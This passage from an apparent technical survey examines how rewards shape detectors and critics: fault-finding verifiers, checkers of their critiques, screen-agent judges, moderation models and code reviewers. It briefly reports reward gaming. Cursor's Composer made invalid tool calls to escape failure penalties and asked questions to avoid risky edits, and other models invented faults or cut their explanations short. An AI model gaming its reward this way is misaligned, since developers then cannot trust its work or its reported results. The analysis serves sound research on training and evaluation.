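| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the check, a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof a low grade lost no reward if the fault it named was not real. With the check, naming one suspected fault gives an average reward equal to the probability that the fault is real, while giving the low grade without naming a fault gives 0.5. Naming the fault is therefore the better choice only if it is more than 50% likely to be real.

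The meta-verifier does not penalize missed faults. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones, so a verifier that stays silent can lose reward only through its grade. That penalty is mild for a proof with minor errors, because a verifier that overlooks them and gives the top grade still earns 0.5.

On held-out proofs, the check raised the average quality score of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. But the meta-verifier assigned these scores, and the verifier had been trained to earn high scores from it. Some of the gain may come from analyses that score higher without being more truthful, and only new expert ratings could show how much.

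Shao and colleagues used the same check against the opposite fault. When they asked a model to write a proof and then assess it, the model tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They trained it with a reward of 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. That score is again the accuracy of the grade multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. A model that writes a fundamentally flawed proof earns 0.24 if it explains the flaw correctly and nothing if it claims success. A model that writes a correct proof and assesses it correctly earns 1, so admitting errors never earns more than fixing them.

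### What checking costs and what happens when the checker errs

Checking each flag requires expert ratings of critiques, a second trained model and extra computation for every critique. Shao and colleagues later used the two models to grade new proofs automatically.

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times, and a majority of the checks has to confirm it.
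3. If at least k confirmed analyses give the lowest grade that any analysis gave, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets the top grade. In all other cases, the developers discard it or send it to experts.

Grading a proof takes 72 model runs if all eight analyses find faults in it and each analysis is checked eight times. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures. Discarding disputed proofs also probably removes the subtle cases from which a verifier could learn most.

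Repeated checks help if the checker's mistakes are independent. If each check has a 20% chance of accepting an invented fault, a majority of five checks will accept it only 5.8% of the time. But if the checker makes the same mistake every time it sees that fault, five checks are no better than one.

Asking for many analyses also raises the risk of confirming a false fault. If 10% of the analyses of a sound proof report a nonexistent fault and 5.8% of those pass the check, about 0.6% of analyses end in a confirmed false fault. Across 64 analyses, the chance of at least one is 31%. Requiring two confirmed analyses reduces it to 5%, which is a good reason to set k above 1. However, raising k also means that proofs with real but hard-to-find faults will more often be left without a grade.

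When the checker's verdicts serve as a reward, its errors can again lead the critic to invent faults or stay silent. Suppose a complaint earns 1 point if the checker accepts it and loses c points if the checker rejects it, while silence earns nothing. By the threshold formula, complaining earns more on average than silence when the chance of acceptance is above c / (1 + c). With c = 0.25, the threshold is 20%, so if the checker accepts 30% of invented faults, the critic earns more by inventing faults than by saying nothing, whatever the text contains. With c = 1, the threshold is 50%, so if the checker accepts only 40% of real but subtle faults, the critic earns more by leaving them out, even when it is certain they are real.

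A checker's average error rate can also be misleading. A checker might accept only 5% of invented faults overall but nearly all of one kind, such as vague complaints that a step lacks justification. Reinforcement learning would then train the critic to make that kind of complaint more often, and the checker's error rate would rise during training. Developers can guard against this by having experts rate samples of the critic's latest output, and by retraining the checker when it accepts too many invented faults.

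### Rewarding criticism by the revision that follows

A developer can reward critiques that lead to a correct revision, as Yang and colleagues did, instead of checking each complaint. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such rewards on school mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter critic and a separate solver that stayed fixed during training.

| Solver's first and second answers | Reward for the final answer | Reward for the change | Reward for correction |
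|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With the rewards for the final answer and for the change, the critic became too conservative, preserving correct answers but doing little to fix wrong ones. The reward for correction made it too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but was also more likely to spoil correct ones.

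The arithmetic predicts this pattern. The first two rewards differ only by the correctness of the first answer, which the critique can't affect, so the same critiques score best under both. The rates assumed earlier for Yang and colleagues' critic were that a justified complaint fixes 30% of wrong answers and a false alarm spoils half of the right ones. At those rates, complaining raises the expected reward under the first two rewards only if the answer is at least 63% likely to be wrong. Under the reward for correction, the threshold drops to 25%, because spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2.

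Xi and colleagues found that each of the three rewards improved the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong answers but worsened its verdicts on the other kind. They therefore train the critic in two stages. First, they reward only a correct verdict on the original answer. Then they keep that reward, add the reward for the final answer and penalize drift from the first-stage model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on others.

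*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports similar results for a 9-billion-parameter model that writes web pages with the help of a critic. A staged combination of a reward for correct verdicts and a reward for useful criticism did better than either reward alone or both from the start. Which single reward did better depended on the benchmark.

A reward based on revisions still doesn't measure whether the complaints are true. The solver may recheck its answer after a false complaint and find a different, real mistake, or it may be unable to use a true complaint to correct the answer.

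### Training a model to respond to criticism

Criticism can also do harm because the model that receives it changes its answer too easily. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that receives the criticism. The model answers a multiple-choice science question, receives a stock message that doubts, questions or supports its answer, and answers again. The messages contain no facts about the question, so the model has to decide from its own reasoning whether to change its answer.

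Even Qwen3-max, a large model, did this badly. On a set of biomedical questions, it changed 4.65% of its answers from wrong to right after such a message and 6.98% from right to wrong. Only 51.16% of its first answers were right, so it abandoned about one in seven of those.

Ordinary GRPO with a reward for the final answer hardly helped. A model with 9 billion parameters went from correcting wrong answers on 2.78% of questions to 3.89%, but it also went from spoiling right answers on 2.68% to 3.72%. Xu and colleagues then gave each of the four possible outcomes its own reward: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −1 for spoiling a right one and −0.1 for leaving a wrong one in place. Compared with ordinary GRPO, an early version with untuned weights raised corrections to 7.54% and cut spoiled answers to 3.33%. Tuning the weights left corrections at about the same level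 and reduced spoiled answers to 2.17%.

The penalty for leaving an error in place resembles a penalty for a missed fault. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model changed more right answers to wrong ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that a mild penalty encourages the model to reconsider, while a strong one teaches it to change its answers whenever someone objects.

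The payoffs explain only part of this. Suppose changing answers fixes half of the wrong ones and spoils every right one. The model should then change an answer when its chance of being wrong is above 76% with no penalty, 74% with a penalty of 0.1 and 70% with a penalty of 0.4. A lower threshold would produce more needless changes, but it should also produce more corrections, not fewer. The published percentages imply that the three test sets contain about 620 questions, so the rise from 3.48% to 5.09% amounts to roughly ten questions. The best penalty could easily differ in another experiment.

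### False approvals when a critic supplies the reward

A critic's verdict can also be the entire reward for another model. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a critic for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. The critic looks at the screenshots from an attempt and approves or rejects the attempt as a whole. It misses a fault when it approves an attempt wrongly, and raises a false alarm when it rejects one wrongly. The published precision and recall treat approval as the positive class.

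Li and colleagues argue that developers should accept somewhat lower recall to avoid false approvals. Let p be the agent's chance of success, ρ the share of successful attempts that the critic approves and α the share of failed attempts that it approves. The agent's average reward is then

α + (ρ − α) × p.

The agent's reward for improving its success rate p is proportional to ρ − α, the rate at which the critic approves successes minus the rate at which it approves failures. If the two rates are equal, the agent gains nothing by succeeding.

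This formula alone doesn't make false approvals worse than missed ones, because raising α by one percentage point has the same effect as lowering ρ by one. The difference ρ − α is Youden's index. The argument also relies on precision, which falls when success is rare. The critic consists of four language-model agents: one picks out the task's milestones, one checks each milestone, one audits the evidence and one decides. The table shows the auditor's effect on a benchmark with equal numbers of successful and failed attempts. The last three columns follow from the published precision and recall.

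| Critic | Precision | Recall | Failures approved | ρ − α | Precision if 10% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the auditor | 85.7% | 88.4% | 14.6% | 0.74 | 40% |
| With the auditor | 92.8% | 82.3% | 6.3% | 0.76 | 59% |

The auditor barely changes ρ − α, but for an agent that succeeds in one in ten attempts, it raises the share of approvals that are correct from less than half to more than half.

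GRPO makes false approvals on hard tasks more worrying. Li and colleagues sampled four attempts per task. If all four fail and the critic rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the agent doesn't change. If the critic wrongly approves one, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and training makes the failure more likely. Assuming the critic's errors are independent, at least one false approval occurs in 47% of groups where all four attempts fail without the auditor, and in 23% with it. By contrast, if one attempt succeeds and the critic rejects all four, the agent loses a chance to learn but doesn't learn anything wrong.

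The argument reverses on easy tasks. When all four attempts succeed, false approvals can't happen, and wrongly rejecting one attempt gives it an advantage of −1.73. The best balance therefore shifts towards recall as the agent improves.

Li and colleagues also warn against letting recall fall too far. In one experiment, they removed the final decision and approved an attempt only if it passed every milestone. Precision stayed high at 89.7%, but recall dropped to 5% because many successful attempts included a clumsy step. The value of ρ − α was then only about 0.04, so an agent trained on this critic's approvals would receive almost no useful signal.

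Training with the full critic produced better agents than training with a simpler judge that used the same underlying model but looked only at the last two screens. An agent with 4 billion parameters that started at 45.3% on AndroidWorld, a test of everyday phone tasks, reached 51.3% with the full critic and 46.1% with the simpler judge. The full critic had both higher precision and higher recall on the benchmark, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding false approvals.

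## Reports from companies that use trained detectors

Companies that run detectors on live traffic often set the acceptable number of false alarms after training rather than through the training reward. Their reports describe larger systems than those in most of the experiments above but contain fewer controlled comparisons.

### Recall at a fixed precision

Liu and colleagues trained moderation models on three tasks drawn from Meta's production data. The basic reward gives one point for each correct verdict, which puts the decision threshold at 50%.

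The developers account for false alarms afterwards, when they choose a cut-off on the model's probability of "violation" to meet a target for precision, recall or cost. One of their main measures is recall at 90% precision, the highest recall any cut-off can reach while at least 90% of the flagged posts are real violations. Neither flagging everything nor flagging nothing scores well on this measure, because the first has a precision equal to the base rate of violations and the second has a recall of zero.

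A precision target of 90% allows, on average, one false alarm for every nine correct flags. If 100 posts are each 98% likely to violate the policy and another 50 are each 74% likely, flagging all 150 gives an expected precision of 90%. The cut-off can therefore include posts that are well below 90% likely to be violations.

The target also holds only at the validation set's base rate, so precision will be lower if violations are rarer in live traffic.

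### Why scores near 0 and 1 are hard to use

A cut-off works only if the scores separate strong cases from doubtful ones. Suppose a validation set has 200 violations, and the model gives a score of about 0.99 to 100 posts, of which 80 are violations. Flagging all 100 gives a precision of 80%, and a higher cut-off splits them more or less at random. Recall at 90% precision is then close to zero, although the model has found 40% of the violations. If better scores put 66 violations among the top 70 posts, flagging those 70 would give a precision of 94% and a recall of 33%.

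Liu and colleagues tried to spread out the bunched scores of their moderation models by adding a reflection step. The model gives a first decision, answers narrower questions (such as whether the post contains a link) and then gives a final decision. They tested this only on the third task, where it raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every cut-off, rose only from 0.77 to 0.89, so most of the gain was at the strict end of the scale. They give no uncertainty intervals for these figures.

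Averaging over several chains of reasoning helped much less. On the second task, averaging four sampled chains raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 compared with a single answer generated without random sampling, and averaging 32 chains did no better. A single randomly sampled chain already raised recall by 0.03, so averaging added only about 0.02.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found the same bunching of scores in models that they had not trained by reinforcement learning. Their safety classifier, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, was more accurate when it reasoned before answering. But with the cut-off set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, its recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. These confident mistakes receive the same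 scores as correct flags, so a cut-off strict enough to exclude the mistakes also excludes the correct flags. Asking the models to state their confidence in words worked even worse, giving zero recall at the 1% limit on several data sets. Combining the scores produced with and without reasoning kept the advantages of each.

### Shrinking explanations and a four-part reward

Liu and colleagues describe an exploit that involved the length of explanations rather than the flag rate. The reward was based on the final label, so a short explanation earned as much as a long one if the label was right. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, leaving little more than a verdict. Factual errors also appeared to fall during training, but mainly because shorter answers contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

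The researchers then combined four rewards with equal weights:

- one for a correct verdict
- one for the required format
- one for an explanation within a target length
- one for reasoning that meets a rubric, scored by a judge model or by using human annotations

The table shows results on the first task, with intervals in brackets. The last column is an estimate from recall divided by precision.

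| Model | Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 | Posts flagged per 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Verdict and format | 0.58 (0.47–0.68) | 0.43 (0.34–0.52) | 0.49 | 135 |
| | With length | 0.61 (0.48–0.75) | 0.41 (0.30–0.54) | 0.49 | 149 |
| | With length and rubric | 0.71 (0.59–0.83) | 0.54 (0.43–0.67) | 0.61 | 131 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | Verdict and format | 0.49 (0.39–0.59) | 0.46 (0.37–0.55) | 0.47 | 107 |
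| | With length | 0.67 (0.55–0.80) | 0.45 (0.34–0.57) | 0.54 | 149 |
| | With length and rubric | 0.69 (0.57–0.81) | 0.54 (0.42–0.67) | 0.60 | 128 |

For Qwen 3 8B, the full reward raised both recall and precision and left the number of flags almost unchanged, so the model seems to have become better at telling violations from harmless posts. But the intervals overlap, so chance could account for much of the gain. The second model improved by a similar amount, which makes a real effect more likely. Recall was not near 1 for any of the models, so none came close to flagging everything.

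Liu and colleagues also weight rewards by inverse frequency so that common labels don't dominate training. They don't explain where the weights enter the calculation. If a weight multiplies the whole reward for a post, GRPO's standardization cancels it.

Other training settings affected results at least as much as the reward did. On the first task, the score rose from 0.17 with eight rollouts per post to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to more reliable comparisons between answers. More rollouts also make unanimous groups rarer. If the model flags a post 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain no flags, compared with 4% of groups of 64.

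They also sampled six answers for each of 677 training posts and got mixed verdicts on 61. Training on those 61 alone gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the whole set. That fits the earlier point that the model learns nothing from unanimous groups.

Qwen 3 8B achieved the F1 of 0.87 on the first task, but it scored at most 0.61 on that task in the reward comparison. Liu and colleagues don't explain the gap. A higher share of violations in one test set could account for only part of it, because with the comparison's recall of 0.71, F1 can't exceed 0.83 whatever the share of violations.

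### When the verdict depends on the text

A later system at Meta used a plain accuracy reward without the same collapse. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system trained to find misleading advertisements. One model summarizes the advertisement and the page it links to, and a second model reads only those summaries and decides whether they match. GRPO trains the first model with a reward of 1 if the second model is right and 0 otherwise, plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ahmed and colleagues found this was enough to keep the summaries faithful and fluent, so they left out separate rewards for those qualities.

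This result concerns the quality of the text, not the flag rate. It doesn't contradict the Meta moderation study, because the two systems differ in at least two ways. Liu and colleagues used no drift penalty, and their model could shorten its explanation without making its verdict less accurate. In the later system, a summary that omits relevant facts makes a wrong verdict more likely, which lowers the reward.

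Ahmed and colleagues report precision and recall for both misleading and legitimate advertisements, which is enough to calculate the flag rate. About 77% of their test set is misleading, after weighting to reflect real traffic. The untrained version of the system flagged about 86% of the advertisements and the fully trained one about 76%. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 87.0 for misleading advertisements at this base rate. The untrained version scored 92.2, even though it wrongly flagged 48% of the legitimate advertisements.

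They also trained a single model directly with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts. It passed 82.1% of legitimate advertisements, more than any other method, but only 64.8% of the advertisements it passed were legitimate. Its results for the two classes imply a different base rate from the other methods' results, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable flag rate.

### Choosing a response instead of a verdict

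*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) argues that a platform's real task is choosing how to respond to suspected abuse. It notes that blocking every user would eliminate abuse, so the system must keep harm to legitimate users within a set limit. The system, which Meta tested against automated data collection on Instagram and Facebook, works in four steps.

1. For each suspicious account, it predicts how much abuse and how much lost legitimate activity would follow each possible action, such as a warning, a CAPTCHA or a temporary ban.
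2. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and picks the action with the best total.
3. Random variation in the predictions makes it occasionally try actions that don't currently look best.
4. A controller tests different weights on a sample of the previous day's accounts and keeps the set with the least predicted abuse within the budget.

The weights work like the multipliers in constrained training, but the system applies them when it chooses an action, so developers can change them without retraining and no standardization cancels them. The occasional trials in step 3 matter because a system that never takes an action gets no new evidence about it.

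Milder actions lower the threshold for intervening. Suppose a classifier gains 1 point for stopping an abusive account and loses 9 for blocking an innocent one. Blocking then has a positive expected score only when the chance of abuse is above 90%. If a CAPTCHA stops 80% of abusive accounts and showing it to an innocent user deducts 0.5 points, using it has a positive expected score above about 38%, and blocking becomes the better choice only above about 98%.

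In randomized tests with about half a million accounts in each group, the system reduced data collection by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, compared with hand-written rules. The number of days users were active rose by 1.4% on Instagram and did not change significantly on Facebook. Wilson and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction in data collection on Facebook partly to its more sophisticated rules.

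They also saw signs that the system was too harsh on users of Instagram's mobile website, so they added a penalty for lost activity there. Active days on the mobile site rose by 68%, and data collection fell by 12%. These figures compare one week with another, so other changes may have contributed. As with the object detectors that drew boxes for absent categories, the score had given too little weight to one kind of error, and adding the missing penalty changed the behaviour.

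### Code reviewers and the value of silence

OpenAI's code reviewer comments on proposed changes to software, known as pull requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they put precision ahead of recall because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments that maximize

p × value of a correct finding − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

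where p is the chance that the finding is correct. A reader has to check true findings as well as false ones, so the cost of checking applies to every comment. Commenting is worthwhile when p is above

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a correct finding + cost of a false alarm).

For example, if checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5, the threshold depends on the finding as follows.

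| Finding | Time saved if correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 60 minutes | 23% |
| Small bug | 15 minutes | 75% |
| Matter of style | 5 minutes | Never worth a comment |

Trębacz and colleagues likewise note that a correct remark about style can do more harm than good. Developers can use written instructions to adjust how much the reviewer reports, from only critical and certain faults to as much as possible. The report doesn't disclose the reward that trained the reviewer, so the formula may describe only the goal.

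The balance also depends on whether the output goes to people or is used to train a model. When an automated check supplies the reward for a model that writes code, OpenAI accepts an over-sensitive checker because catching mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms. *OS-Themis* makes a similar case for strict approval. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat training a reviewer for people as a separate task.

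That reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. These two rates are only a rough guide to precision, since an author may ignore a real bug or make a needless change.

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports a much higher comment rate for its own reviewer, which comments in 71% of reviews and averages about 5.1 comments per review. GitHub doesn't state whether it used reinforcement learning. The two companies' rates don't show which tool flags too much, because neither company gives the share of pull requests that contain a fault worth reporting.

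A measure of precision can also reward silence. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes an evaluation that counts precision as perfect on a pull request where the reviewer makes no suggestions. If precision is averaged over pull requests, a reviewer that stays silent on 70% of them and is right half the time on the rest scores 85%, and one that never comments scores 100%. OpenHands also measures recall, which would be zero for the silent reviewer if people made any useful suggestions.

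Cursor built a threshold into the reward for Tab, a tool that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Tab isn't a detector, but it has to choose between showing a suggestion and showing nothing, much as a detector chooses whether to flag. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training update multiplies the gradient by the reward directly instead of standardizing rewards within groups, so the reward values keep their effect.

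The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions that users would have rejected. The actual reward is more complicated, and Jain doesn't compare different thresholds.

Cursor has also described two failed rewards for Composer, its coding agent. Cursor had discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as the one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. At another point, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits, because the reward penalized bad edits but not questions. A detector could learn to stay silent in the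 same way if its reward penalized false alarms but not misses.

### Checks that reveal a trivial policy

Several of these reports contain figures that would reveal a detector drifting towards flagging everything or nothing. The simplest check is to record the flag rate throughout training. Measuring it on a fixed sample keeps the rates comparable, because balancing or filtering changes the mix of items in the training batches. With 1,000 items and a flag rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a large drift would be visible. It also helps to record the share of groups with unanimous verdicts, because training stalls as that share approaches 100%.

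The flag rate should be read alongside recall on each class, meaning the share of bad items flagged and the share of clean items passed. Ahmed and colleagues provide an example with a version of their system trained on synthetic misleading advertisements instead of real ones. The flag rates below are calculated from their precision and recall.

| Training round | Flag rate | Misleading ads flagged | Legitimate ads passed | F1, misleading | F1, legitimate |
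|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 92.0% | 75.1% | 92.3 | 74.3 |
| 2 | 82% | 96.6% | 68.9% | 93.9 | 76.3 |
| 3 | 77% | 93.6% | 78.0% | 93.6 | 78.2 |

In the second round, both F1 scores rose even though the system wrongly flagged another 6% of legitimate advertisements. A developer watching only F1 would have missed this shift towards flagging, which reversed in the next round.

Testing at several base rates provides another check. If a detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same while the mix of items changes, then

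flag rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × base rate.

The flag rate of a useful detector rises with the share of bad items. For a trivial policy, recall equals the false-positive rate, so the flag rate doesn't depend on that share.

| Detector | Bad items flagged | Clean items passed | Flag rate at 50% bad | Flag rate at 20% bad | Flag rate at 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
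| Useful | 90% | 90% | 50% | 26% | 14% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flags 30% at random | 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Almost silent | 5% | 99.9% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The last detector responds to the content, so it isn't trivial, but its recall is so low that it is nearly useless for finding faults. Its precision would be 98% on balanced data but only 72% if 5% of the items were bad.

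Systems need these checks after release as well. Wilson and colleagues tracked how often their system chose a new warning for suspicious Instagram accounts. The rate fell from 13% to 4% in about a month, and an investigation found that some abusers had learned to get past the warning. A change in the flag rate can therefore come from a change in users' behavior rather than a fault in the detector. Averages can also hide errors. Wilson and colleagues mention legitimate users whose heavy activity looks automated, a group so small that treating them too harshly barely affects the overall cost.

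### What company reports leave out

Company reports rarely include failed runs. The accounts of Composer's broken tool calls and of over-enforcement on Instagram are exceptions. Liu and colleagues describe explanations getting shorter but no collapse in the flag rate. There may have been no collapse, or the developers may have stopped such runs early or not thought them worth reporting.

Company reports also rarely give live flag rates, and they give base rates even less often. Liu and colleagues give neither for their three tasks, so readers can't work out how many harmless posts the detectors would flag in use. OpenAI and GitHub publish how often their reviewers comment, but not how often the reviewers miss a fault. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so their test can't count a bug that both reviewers and people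 missed.

User reactions have the same gap, because users can accept or reject only the flags they see. To estimate live recall, a company has to check a random sample of the items its detector passed. If 1% of those items are faulty, checking 10,000 would find about 100 misses, enough to estimate the total number of misses to within roughly 20%. If 0.1% are faulty, the same precision takes 100,000 checks.

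The experiments on Instagram and Facebook come closest to measuring harm on live traffic, since they assigned accounts at random and tracked the effect on users. But a classifier set to 90% precision had already flagged every account in them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the system would treat ordinary accounts, where false alarms could be far more common.
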